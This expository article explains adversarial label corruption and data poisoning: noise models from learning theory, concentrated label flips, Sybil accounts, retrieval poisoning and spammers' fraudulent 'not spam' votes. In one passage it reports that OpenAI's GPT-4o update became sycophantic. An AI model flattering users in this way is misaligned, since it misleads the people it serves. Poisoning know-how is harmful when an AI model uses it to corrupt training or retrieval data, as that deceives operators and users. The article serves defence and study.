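# Adversarially corrupted labels: what happens when wrong labels are chosen by an attacker

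## How posts, votes and ratings become labels

Adversarially corrupted labels are wrong answers that someone has deliberately placed in a machine learning system's training data. Learning theorists have studied malicious errors since the 1980s, and computer security researchers usually call such tampering data poisoning. The problem matters in practice because many systems take their labels from people nobody has vetted, such as users who press a spam button, shoppers who leave star ratings, paid annotators, and people who write posts and replies. Most methods for handling wrong labels assume that these people make mistakes by accident.

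A label is the answer attached to a training example. An email might be labelled "spam", a news story "false", and a pair of chatbot replies "answer A is better". A classifier is a program that sorts new cases into categories. To build one, an algorithm usually searches for a rule that reproduces the labels in a collection of examples.

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the example of a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During a training period, officers search every traveller thoroughly and label each one as a smuggler or not. The official then chooses a rule based only on visible traits, such as hairstyle or nervousness, and applies it to people nobody has searched.

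If every label is correct, the official can keep any rule that fits all the travellers seen so far. A single wrong label can ruin that method, since there may then be no rule that fits everything. Angluin and Laird therefore ask for less: take the rule with the fewest disagreements. This is empirical risk minimisation, and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, writes the quantity to minimise as

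$$\hat R_S(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

Here $S$ is a sample of $m$ examples, $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, and $h$ is a candidate rule. The bracket equals 1 when the rule's output differs from the label and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a mail company has 100 labelled emails and two candidate rules. Rule A disagrees with 4 of the labels and rule B with 9, so the company picks A. Then somebody reverses three labels, all on emails where A had matched the label and B had not. Each reversal adds one disagreement for A and removes one for B. A now disagrees with 7 labels and B with 6, so the company picks B.

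The formula does not use the correct answers, so Diochnos distinguishes a rule's risk, its error rate against correct answers, from its disagreement rate, its error rate against whatever labels arrive. An algorithm working from public contributions can compute only the disagreement rate.

### From a contribution to a label

The most direct way for users to create labels is by clicking a button. A mail user who clicks "report spam" labels a message, and *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* (2022) describes earlier work that used readers' reports in a similar way to train misinformation detectors. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT's responses to teach its models. In an update on 25 April 2025, it added a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to raise,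 based on those clicks. The updated model was sycophantic, even though the clicks came from ordinary users and no attack was involved. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the sycophancy in combination.

Giving a rating or comparison takes a little more thought. The person chooses a number of stars, marks an item "helpful" or "not helpful", or picks one answer over another. Several people often rate the same item, and the operator averages their scores or takes the majority view, so one careless person does little harm. Paid crowd work commonly works the same way. X also collects ratings of its fact-checking notes, but it does not decide the outcome for a note by average or majority. The preference labels used to train chatbots also start as ratings or comparisons, but a label may come from a single person.

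Replies become labels even though nobody asked the repliers to judge the post. A reader writes "this is fake, the photo is from 2015" under a post. One program classifies the reply's stance as a denial, and another combines the stances of many replies into a verdict on the post. *A Weakly Supervised Approach for Classifying Stance in Twitter Replies* (2021) mentions predicting the truth of rumours as an application of stance detection. *Mining Disinformation and Fake News* (2020) treats posting, commenting on and recommending a story as implicit judgments that can also serve as labels. Researchers call this weak social supervision, "weak" because the signals are noisy and indirect.

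Reactions are an attractive source of labels because they are plentiful, while checked labels are scarce. But *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (2019) points out that early detection has to work with minimal engagement, because a story with many reactions has already reached many people. An early label therefore rests on few replies, and a handful of accounts could supply most of them.

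In the remaining route, an author's claim becomes the label without a rater judging it. For example, a forum post says a bridge opened in 1932, and somebody building a question-answering dataset records "1932" as the correct answer. Language models learn this way on an enormous scale, because their training consists largely of predicting the next word of existing text, and the word the author wrote counts as correct.

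Systems also use public text without labels. Many chatbots answer a question by searching the web or a document store and composing a reply from what they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A false post they find then becomes evidence for the answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage, after the model has been trained. Deleting a false post from the document store removes it from later searches, but if the post was also used in training, deleting it doesn't change the trained model. Because the same post can be used in both ways, an investigation of any incident should establish which happened.

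### Errors that nobody intended

Label noise means any difference between the labels a learner receives and the correct ones, whatever the cause. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. The definition assumes that a correct label exists, which is doubtful for some questions. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) lists subjectivity as a source of noise, along with poor information, expert mistakes and encoding errors. For example, two experts annotating the same electrocardiogram often draw slightly different boundaries.

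The simplest model of accidental error is Angluin and Laird's random classification noise. A reliable process draws each example, and its label is then reversed with probability $\eta$, independently of the other examples. The rate $\eta$ must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information. Accidental errors include a customs officer occasionally overlooking smuggled goods and a phone user tapping the wrong button.

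Class-dependent noise has a different error rate for each correct label. Spam reports have this kind of noise because many users delete spam without reporting it, while few report a letter from a friend. If 60% of spam goes unreported and users report 1% of good mail by mistake, most of the labels on spam are wrong. A report is still strong evidence of spam, because users report 40% of spam and only 1% of good mail. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states the general condition that the two error rates must add up to less than 1.

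The error rate can also vary with the individual example, which is called instance-dependent noise. In the same work's medical example, people mislabel a blurry X-ray more often than a clear one. This noise tends to be concentrated in the borderline cases that a classifier most needs to get right. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) finds both random slips and errors on difficult examples in crowd labelling, and predicts that the slips will be easy to fix and the errors on difficult examples harder.

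Researchers have limited evidence of how well these models describe real annotators. Frénay and Kabán reported in 2014 that few datasets came with the actual labeling mistakes identified, so most experiments injected artificial ones. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a common way to generate instance-dependent noise that relies on randomly drawn directions in the data, and warns that the result may not resemble the errors of human experts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that human errors have a structure that depends on the item, the annotator and the context, and that the mechanisms behind them remain poorly understood. A method that does well on injected noise may therefore do worse on real errors. Even an accurate model of tired or confused annotators would not describe an attacker, who can choose the mistakes that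 hurt the classifier most.

### Errors that somebody chose

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes benign noise, which affects all examples in the same way, from adversarial noise, where an adversary may corrupt different examples differently to defeat the learner. Theorists use several adversarial models, whose names are easy to confuse.

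Under random classification noise, each label is flipped with a fixed probability. Malicious classification noise uses the same probability to determine when an adversary may flip a label. The adversary can take earlier examples and earlier decisions into account when deciding whether to do so. Diochnos remarks that this tends to produce fewer wrong labels than random noise at the same rate, because the adversary can choose to leave a label correct.

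Under malicious noise, chance still determines which examples the adversary can corrupt, but the adversary may replace the example itself as well as its label. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, assumes an adversary that has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the distribution of examples and the internal state of the learning algorithm. The assumption is deliberately extreme, because a guarantee that holds against such an adversary also holds against weaker ones.

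*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) introduced nasty noise, in which the adversary inspects the whole sample and then replaces examples of its choice with arbitrary ones. Only the number of replacements is random, and it averages a fraction $\eta$ of the sample. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) identifies the adversary's advantage over malicious noise as the power to remove good examples as well as add bad ones. For example, if a sample of 10,000 emails contains twelve instances of a new scam, a nasty adversary can remove all twelve.

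| Model | Who picks the examples | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance | The label, which always flips |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance | The label, if the adversary wishes |
| Malicious noise | Chance | The example and its label |
| Nasty noise | The adversary, after seeing the whole sample | The example and its label |
| Label-flipping attack | The attacker | The label |

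Diochnos uses the property in the middle column to distinguish noise from poisoning. Under noise, a random process gives the adversary opportunities to corrupt the data as they are generated, and the adversary takes these as they come, with no fixed limit on their number. Under poisoning, the attacker has a budget from the start and chooses the targets. By that test, nasty noise is a kind of poisoning despite its name, and so is a label-flipping attack.

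The distinction carries over fairly well to real platforms. A crowd worker who receives tasks at random and answers some of them dishonestly is close to malicious classification noise. A voter who can browse the site and choose which posts to vote on is a poisoner. People who write the posts that later serve as training data control the examples too, so a model in which only labels change no longer fits. Angluin and Laird had already limited their model to settings where one reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, noisy one classifies them.

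Frénay and Kabán use "noise not at random" for errors that depend on an example's features, including mistakes in labeling blurry X-rays, while Diochnos uses it only for adversarial corruption.

### What an attacker wants, knows and can afford

Some attackers want to wreck the system for everybody, for example by making a spam filter so inaccurate that users switch it off. NIST calls this an availability breakdown. Others want particular outputs, which is an integrity violation. The narrowest form is the targeted attack, which is meant to cause errors on particular cases while overall accuracy stays normal. For example, a seller who wants one product to look good has no interest in damaging the other recommendations, so the operator's usual accuracy test will probably miss the change.

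Attackers also differ in how much they know. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows the training data and the model, and may also know the defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and uses the same interface as everyone else, for instance by sending test messages to a private mailbox to see which ones the filter stops. Gray-box attackers fall in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, while white-box analysis tests a system against the worst case.

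The attacker's budget is the number or share of labels that the attacker can corrupt. A share can be misleading because the attacker can concentrate the false labels on one item. On a site with a million ratings, 100 false ones are 0.01% of the total, but if they all go to a new product with 40 honest ratings, they make up 71% of that product's ratings.

On most platforms the attacker's budget depends on the number of accounts they control, because each account gets one vote per item. Operators rely on this limit when they ask several people the same question. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes how this safeguard fails in computer networks when one party poses as many and so controls a large part of a system that relies on redundancy for its safety. Sybil accounts are accounts that one party runs but presents as independent people. If a site takes the majority view of five raters,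 three Sybil accounts among them can decide the label. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

Social media companies are central authorities, but they commonly use a weak check, a code texted to a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports the cost of passing this check. In the year to July 2025, verifying a fake account cost on average $0.10 on X and Instagram and $0.12 on Amazon, so 10,000 X accounts would cost about $1,000. The average across platforms was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. In the study's tests, attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of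 the time with another.

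## What changes when an attacker chooses the errors

Random mistakes in the labels slow learning, but they don't change which rule is best. The proof assumes that mistakes occur without regard to which rule they help, so it doesn't hold when an attacker chooses them.

### Why random flips keep the ranking

Suppose a rule has true error rate $e$, and chance flips each label with probability $\eta$, independently of everything else. The rule can disagree with an observed label in two ways. It may be wrong where the label is correct, which has probability $e(1-\eta)$, or right where the label is wrong, which has probability $(1-e)\eta$. Together these give

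$$\text{disagreement}=e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)e.$$

Because $\eta$ is below one half, $1-2\eta$ is positive, so a rule with a higher true error also disagrees with more of the labels on average. With $\eta=0.2$, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels on average, and a rule with a true error of 0.1 disagrees with 26%. This result comes from Angluin and Laird, and Diochnos points out that this ordering holds even when no candidate rule is perfect.

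The noise does shrink the differences. The two rules were 10 percentage points apart and are now 6 apart. A learner sees only a sample, so it has to estimate each rule's disagreement rate to within 3 points to be sure of telling 20% from 26%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, then gives the number of examples. If the candidates form a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ that contains the correct rule, it is enough to have

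$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta_b)^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

With that many examples, the rule with the fewest disagreements has a true error below $\varepsilon$, except with probability at most $\delta$. Here $\eta_b$ is an upper limit on the noise rate. For 1,000 candidates, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives about 5,900 examples when the limit is 0.2, about 53,000 when it is 0.4, and about 212,000 when it is 0.45. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Laird's tighter bound grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. A finite amount of data is enough for any noise rate below one half.

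The learner does not need to know the limit in advance. A perfect rule has a disagreement rate of exactly $\eta$, so the lowest rate among the candidates gives a rough estimate of how noisy the labels are. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries a limit of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, drawing a larger sample each time, and stops once some rule's disagreement rate is clearly below the limit being tried.

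All of this rests on multiplying $e$ by $\eta$. That is legitimate only if a label's chance of being wrong has nothing to do with whether the rule is wrong on the same example. Without the assumption, the disagreement rate is

$$e+\eta-2\Pr(\text{rule wrong and label wrong}),$$

where $\eta$ is now simply the share of wrong labels. The last term appears because there are only two possible labels, so a wrong rule agrees with a wrong label. Independence fixes that term at $2e\eta$. An attacker can make it much larger for a bad rule by putting every wrong label on an example that the bad rule gets wrong. The bad rule's disagreement rate then drops to $e-\eta$, while the perfect rule's is still $\eta$. The bad rule wins whenever $e$ is less than $2\eta$.

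### Fifty-one flips in one place

For example, a learner might have 1,000 posts, 100 on each of ten topics. All the posts on a topic have the same correct label, and the learner gives each topic the label that most of its posts carry. The learner will get a topic wrong only if at least 51 of its posts are mislabeled.

If 51 flips land on posts at random, each group receives about five. A majority changes only if all 51 land in the same group, which has a probability below 1 in $10^{50}$. Even at a 20% noise rate, which produces about 200 wrong labels, the chance that any group loses its correct majority is less than one in a hundred million. But an attacker who puts 51 flips into one group makes the learner wrong about every post in it, or 10% of all posts.

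The correct rule now disagrees with 51 labels, while the rule that is wrong about the attacked group disagrees with 49, so a learner that minimises disagreements chooses the wrong rule. The fit looks normal because a disagreement rate of 4.9% is close to the share of wrong labels in ordinary datasets. A learner that estimated its noise rate from the best-fitting rule would get 4.9% and would not flag a problem.

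Diochnos gives a general version in which the examples are strings of $n$ zeros and ones, all equally likely, and the correct label depends only on how many ones a string has. Strings with the same number of ones form a layer, which corresponds to one of the ten groups. The attacker selects layers until they make up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of all strings, then flips slightly more than half of the labels in each. The largest layer's share of all strings shrinks as $n$ grows, so the attacker can stop very close to $\varepsilon$. Flipping just over $\varepsilon/2$ of all labels therefore forces an error of at least $\varepsilon$ on any learner that minimises disagreements.

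Collecting more data does not fix this, because the attacker's budget is a share of the data and grows with it. A large sample makes the attack more reliable, because the attacker needs every chosen layer to appear in the sample, and some may be missing from a small one.

The share of labels an attacker flips limits the damage. Each flipped label changes the difference between two rules' disagreement counts by at most two, so flipping a share $b$ of the labels cannot make the learner choose a rule that is wrong on more than $2b$ of the sample. An operator who could limit attackers to 0.1% of all labels would lose at most 0.2% of overall accuracy in this way. But this limit applies to overall accuracy, so it does not protect a single group, such as all the posts about one company, from a targeted attack.

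### When the attacker also supplies examples

So far the attacker has picked targets from the whole sample. Under malicious noise, the attacker can act only on randomly selected examples. Kearns and Li proved that even this attacker, who seems much weaker, can defeat any learning algorithm, including those that do not minimise disagreements.

The proof needs just two kinds of example. Suppose 90% of a company's incoming mail is ordinary letters and 10% comes from one new sender. The company must choose between two rules that both accept the letters, but one accepts the new sender's mail and the other marks it as spam. It wants a rule with an error below $\varepsilon=0.1$. Misclassifying the new sender's mail gives an error of exactly 0.1, so the company has to choose the correct rule.

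With probability $\eta$, the attacker may replace an incoming training example with anything. Each time, the attacker submits a message from the new sender with the wrong label. The learner then receives the following mixture.

| Example | Probability | With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=1/11$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter, correct label | $(1-\eta)(1-\varepsilon)$ | 9/11 |
| New sender, correct label | $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ | 1/11 |
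| New sender, wrong label | $\eta$ | 1/11 |

The last two rows are equal when $\eta=\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which for $\varepsilon=0.1$ is 1/11, or about 9%. Each message from the new sender is then equally likely to be labelled "spam" or "fine". If the sender's correct label were the opposite one, the attacker would reverse the wrong labels, and the company would receive exactly the same mixture. An algorithm that succeeds 95% of the time when the sender is honest must therefore fail 95% of the time when the sender is a spammer. Collecting a million more messages would only confirm that the two labels are equally common. At higher noise rates, the attacker can keep the balance exact by submitting honest examples whenever it has more opportunities than it needs.

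The attacker succeeds here by adding examples to a rare category. If the same attacker could only change labels, about one in eleven of the new sender's messages would be mislabeled, and most would still have the correct label.

The limit is a worst case over distributions, that is, over how common each kind of example is. It comes from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A standard PAC algorithm must, with high probability, find a rule with small error for any distribution. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that this requirement keeps assumptions about the environment to a minimum, since a designer may know little about where the algorithm will be used. Kearns and Li could therefore choose a distribution that suited their proof, in which the disputed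 category makes up exactly $\varepsilon$ of the examples.

The same attacker may fail on a more favourable distribution. Suppose the new sender accounts for 30% of the mail. With $\eta=1/11$, a training example is a correctly labelled message from that sender with probability 3/11 and a wrongly labelled one with probability 1/11, so a simple majority gets the label right. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible mail stream, but a learner may still do well on a particular one. This is of limited help to a public platform, which always has new senders, products and rumours with few honest labels yet.

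### Malice without a choice of target

Under malicious classification noise, the adversary can no longer supply examples and can only choose whether to flip each randomly selected label. The errors can still depend on one another and on the examples.

Letting an attacker choose which labels to corrupt does not increase the amount of data needed, as long as the set of candidate rules is finite and contains the correct one. Robert Sloan proved that the sample size given above for random noise also suffices for malicious classification noise, at any rate below one half. Diochnos gives a short proof. It starts with the sample that random noise would have produced, in which every label the adversary has a chance to corrupt is flipped. If the sample is large enough, the correct rule very probably has fewer disagreements with the labels than every bad rule. The adversary may then restore some of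 the flipped labels to their correct values. Each restoration removes one disagreement from the correct rule. A bad rule also loses one if it is right on that example and gains one if it is wrong. The correct rule's lead over a bad rule therefore stays the same or grows by two, so the adversary's choices can only help the learner compared with random noise.

In the ten-group example, an adversary of this kind with a 20% rate gets the chance to flip about 20 labels in each group. Even if it flips all of them in one group, the other 80 or so keep the majority correct. The attacker with 51 flips controls far fewer labels, but it can defeat the learner because it chooses where the errors fall.

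Sloan's theorem depends on the correct rule being among the candidates. Suppose the best available rule, A, has a true error of 0.10, its rival B has a true error of 0.15, and they never err on the same example. Random noise at $\eta=0.2$ gives disagreement rates of 0.26 and 0.29, so A still wins. Now let the adversary flip offered labels only where A is right and B is wrong. A's disagreement rate becomes $0.10+0.2\times0.15=0.13$ and B's becomes $0.15-0.2\times0.15=0.12$, so B wins. The proof no longer works because a restored label can now count against A. Practical classifiers rarely include a perfect rule, so an operator who has merely assigned rating tasks at random should not rely on the theorem. Random assignment is still useful because it prevents an attacker from concentrating all the false labels on one item.

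### Enough data but too much computation

Sloan's theorem covers the number of examples but not the computing time. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can mean searching an enormous set of candidates. Angluin and Laird showed that this is NP-hard even for very simple rules that flag a message if it has every feature on some list. A fast method that always worked would therefore also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Under random noise, an algorithm can avoid the search by using statistics from a large sample to decide which features to drop from the list, and so learn a good rule quickly.

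Theorists have studied this problem most closely for halfspaces. A halfspace is a rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, as a spam filter does when it gives points for suspicious words. Under random classification noise, algorithms can learn halfspaces to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Learning becomes harder when the error rate varies from one example to another.

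Massart noise is instance-dependent noise in which no example's error rate exceeds a cap $\eta$ below one half. The learner does not know the individual rates. An adversary under malicious classification noise can imitate Massart noise exactly by flipping the labels it is allowed to change more often for some examples than for others. Any problem is therefore at least as hard under malicious classification noise as under Massart noise.

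Researchers had asked since the 1980s whether a fast algorithm could learn halfspaces under such noise, and the first one with a general guarantee appeared in 2019. Its error is at most slightly above the cap $\eta$, which can be a weak guarantee. Suppose the cap is 20%, but the wrong labels all fall on one unusual kind of post and make up only 0.1% of all labels. The correct halfspace then disagrees with 0.1% of the labels, but the algorithm's error is still only guaranteed to be at most about 20%.

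Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) proved in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve the guarantee by much if a common cryptographic assumption holds. The assumption is that "learning with errors", the problem of detecting a hidden vector behind a set of slightly inaccurate linear equations, takes nearly exponential time to solve. If so, the error that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee is at least some constant multiple of $\eta$, even when the best possible error is close to zero.

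The proof turns the equations into labelled examples. If the equations contain a hidden vector, the labels follow a halfspace with a small amount of Massart noise. If the equations are purely random, the labels are almost unrelated to the examples. Someone with a fast and accurate halfspace learner could then detect the hidden vector by checking how well the learned rule predicts the labels, but the proof assumes that detecting it is infeasible.

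The extra difficulty is computational, since the amount of data needed hardly changes. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) compares types of label noise when the correct rule changes slowly over time, as the features of spam do. With unlimited computing, the unavoidable extra error is about $\sqrt{d\Delta}$ under both random and Massart noise, where $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is how fast the rule changes. Under fully adversarial label noise, it is about $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$. If $d\Delta$ is one in a million, these errors are 0.1% and 1%, ignoring constants.

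Assumptions about the distribution can make the problem easier, and errors at a varying rate then sometimes do less harm than errors at a constant rate. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) studies examples that follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, with one label much rarer than the other. Its method averages the examples carrying the rarer label to find which way the boundary faces. Random flips at a constant rate spoil the average. If 1% of messages are truly spam and chance flips 5% of all labels, about 84% of the messages labelled "spam" are legitimate messages picked at random.

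Mistakes concentrated on borderline messages have the opposite effect. Those messages lie in roughly the same direction as the real spam, so they pull the average the right way. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such noise, the method needs about as many examples to find the direction as it would without noise, up to logarithmic factors. The effect here depends on which messages are mislabeled as well as how many, and an attacker who can choose the messages has no reason to choose ones that help.

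A defender who assumes the data follow a bell-shaped distribution would also want to check that they do. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) examines learners that rely on this assumption and must also test it. It proves that for algorithms that use the data only through averages, the resources needed rise very steeply as the permitted error shrinks. These algorithms include gradient methods, the usual way to train neural networks. According to Mazumdar and colleagues, without any assumption about the distribution, efficient algorithms of this kind cannot in general get below the error $\eta$.

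These theorems rule out a fast general-purpose algorithm that would make Sloan's guarantee practical for every halfspace. They are worst-case results about constructed data, so they don't imply that a given spam filter will fail.

### Adding examples and removing them

In the nasty noise model, the attacker can both choose which examples to corrupt and replace them entirely. Blanc and colleagues asked how much more this helps an attacker than malicious noise does.

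For any class of rules that meets mild conditions, there is an error level that no deterministic rule can be guaranteed to beat. Under malicious noise it is $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is Kearns and Li's limit solved for the error, and it equals 0.1 at $\eta=1/11$. Under nasty noise it is $2\eta$, as the two-category example shows. Let the new sender's share of the mail be $2\eta$. A nasty adversary uses its whole budget to reverse the labels on half of that sender's messages, which makes the two labels equally common. At a noise rate of 10%, these error levels are about 11% under malicious noise and 20% under nasty noise. Rules that sometimes decide at random can do somewhat better.

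With unlimited computing time, an algorithm can search through all the candidates and get within a constant factor of both lower bounds, so nasty noise is at most moderately worse. Blanc and colleagues therefore concentrated on fast algorithms, and found that how much worse nasty noise is depends on whether the algorithm has to work for every distribution.

If it does, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent. Suppose a fast algorithm reaches error $\varepsilon$ under malicious noise at rate $\eta$. Then there is a fast algorithm that copes with nasty noise at the same rate, with an error of at most

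$$1.01\,\big(\varepsilon(1-\eta)+\eta\big).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is the malicious floor $\eta/(1-\eta)$, this equals $2\eta$ apart from the factor of 1.01, so the conversion loses almost nothing.

The nasty adversary gains little here from being able to delete good examples. Deleting a third of the messages about one subject leaves a sample that looks like it came from a distribution where that subject is rarer, and an algorithm that works for every distribution already works for that one. The adversary's other advantage is that it sees the whole sample before acting. Blanc and colleagues dealt with this by building on an earlier proof that such foresight adds little power in a broad range of problems.

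The usual way to make a learner more reliable is to set aside part of the data for testing, split the rest, train a separate rule on each part, and keep the rule that does best on the test data. This can fail against a nasty adversary, who sees all the data at once and can coordinate the corruption of the training and test parts. The test scores may then be misleading, which matters to anyone who tests a model on held-back data. Blanc and colleagues found a more complicated procedure that works but needs moderately more data and time.

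### When the distribution is fixed

The equivalence fails for algorithms that have to work for only one known distribution. Assuming that one-way functions exist, which is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography, Blanc and colleagues proved that there is a class of rules that a fast algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate $\eta$, but that no fast algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate $\eta/100$. They proved the same with any larger number in place of 100, though the class of rules may be different.

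Each rule in the class depends on a secret key. The labels on some of the examples spell out a codeword, with each bit repeated many times, and an algorithm can work out the key from that codeword. The labels on the other examples are easy to predict with the key but look random without it, so learning the rule requires recovering the key.

A malicious adversary cannot remove the honest examples that reveal a bit of the codeword, so its best option is to add examples with the opposite label. The learner then sees the same example labelled both 0 and 1. It cannot tell which label is correct, but it knows that someone has tampered with the bit, so it treats the bit as missing. The code is designed so that an algorithm can narrow a codeword with missing bits to a short list of possibilities, which it tests on the remaining examples.

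A nasty adversary can replace the honest examples, so it can change a bit from 1 to 0 without leaving contradictory examples. Every codeword in the construction has few 1s, so the adversary can change them all to 0 with little corruption. The resulting string of zeros is the same for every key.

The class is artificial, as Blanc and colleagues say. It proves that a gap is possible but doesn't show that anything similar happens in spam filtering or content moderation. The gap arises because replacing a true label with a false one hides the conflict that would be visible if the false label were added next to it.

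### The cost of discarding contradictions

Many learning methods discard that evidence. Blanc and colleagues say that an algorithm ignores contradictory examples if its output stays the same when somebody adds a pair of identical examples with opposite labels. Besides deliberate data cleaning, this definition covers majority voting, because the two votes cancel out, and choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements. Every rule disagrees with exactly one member of the pair, so adding the pair raises all the counts by one and leaves the ranking the same.

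If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate $\eta$ on a fixed distribution, then a fast algorithm can tolerate nasty noise at any rate below $\eta/2$ on that distribution, with almost the same error. The gap between the two tolerable noise rates, which can otherwise be arbitrarily large, is then at most a factor of two.

In the proof, the factor of two arises because a malicious adversary needs two corrupted examples to imitate a nasty adversary who replaces one honest example with a false one. One contradicts the honest example, so that the algorithm ignores both, and the other is the false replacement. Discarding contradictions thus lets an attacker who can only add examples delete honest ones, using one false example for each deletion. Under the same cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues also proved that the factor of two is unavoidable in general.

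Cleaning a dataset by deleting conflicting pairs of labels can hide disagreement. Suppose 20 honest readers have labelled a news story "true" and an attacker adds 21 labels of "false". Deleting the pairs leaves one "false" label, so the story looks the same as one that a single reader has labelled and nobody has disputed. If the dataset's builder kept all 41 labels, the nearly even split would show that the story was contested, and the builder could leave it out of training or have somebody check it.

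In the theorem's setting, every example has one correct label and honest labels are never wrong, so a contradiction proves tampering. Real readers also disagree because they make mistakes or because the question is unclear, so a conflict is weaker evidence of an attack. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether ignoring contradictions is ever a real handicap for a natural class of rules. In the meantime, keeping a record of the conflict takes little effort, and nobody can recover it from the cleaned data after the builder deletes the contradictory pairs.

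## Fraudulent "not spam" votes in web mail

Web mail services have a "Not spam" button so that people can move legitimate messages out of the spam folder. Spammers have used it to get their own mail delivered. A spammer who controls enough mail accounts can send spam to them and then use each one to vote that the spam is legitimate. A fairly small number of votes may be enough, because they can all go to a single sender.

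### How a click changes a filter

*The War Against Spam*, a 2007 account of Google's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes two uses for users' clicks, one of which is scoring the reputation of senders. Google counts the spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as an IP address or a domain, and turns the counts into a score. The counts combine verdicts from an automatic classifier with those from users who click "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Mail from sources with very low scores goes straight to spam, and scores can change quickly.

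The votes also serve as training data. The learning algorithm that derives rules for recognising abuse relies heavily on users' clicks for its labels. A false vote can therefore raise a sender's score now and also train the next version of the filter to treat similar messages as legitimate.

Most users supply few labels. Many rarely or never report spam, and many hardly ever look in their spam folder. This can spoil the training data even without an attack. Suppose a new scam reaches 1,000 inboxes and 300 recipients report it. If the training program treats every unreported inbox message as legitimate, it learns from 300 copies labelled "spam" and 700 labelled "legitimate". Google avoided this problem by using rules of thumb to choose training messages. It also used methods that learn from a few labelled messages and many unlabelled ones.

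The 700 silent recipients are not trying to help the scammer, and they would probably have ignored a different scam too. A provider can estimate how often people report spam and stop counting silence as approval. That correction doesn't address deliberate false clicks on "Not spam", because each click is an explicit label. But silence does reduce the number of false votes an attacker needs. If 1,000 honest people receive a message and only 50 report it, 51 false votes outnumber the reports.

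Honest people also click the wrong button. *Shades of Gray*, a study of ambiguous email, cites a 2010 survey in which 57% of people who had opened spam said they did so on purpose because they were unsure what it was. Fastmail's *What if “This is spam” really isn't?* reassures customers who report a legitimate message by accident that most providers look for multiple reports. This protects against accidents, but much less against one person with several accounts.

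### The vote gaming attack

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues named this practice the vote gaming attack in *Spam or ham?* (2011). The spammer uses bots (programs running on hijacked computers) to control many compromised web mail accounts. The spammer sends some messages to these accounts as well as to ordinary users, and the bots vote "not spam" on those messages. The votes lead the filter to treat the spam as legitimate, so the spammer can use the sending IP address for longer.

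The buttons in the system that Taylor and colleagues describe let users label only the filter's mistakes, which helps the attacker. Suppose the filter correctly sends a campaign to 100,000 spam folders, 1,000 of which belong to the attacker. The honest recipients have nothing to correct, and most never open the folder. The attacker's 1,000 votes may be almost the only votes on the campaign, although the automatic classifier's verdicts still count against it. Honest users start voting against the campaign only when it reaches their inboxes.

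"Not spam" votes are also scarce in general. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, counted about 1.5 million spam reports a day and only 30,000 "not spam" reports in a sample from one large email provider.

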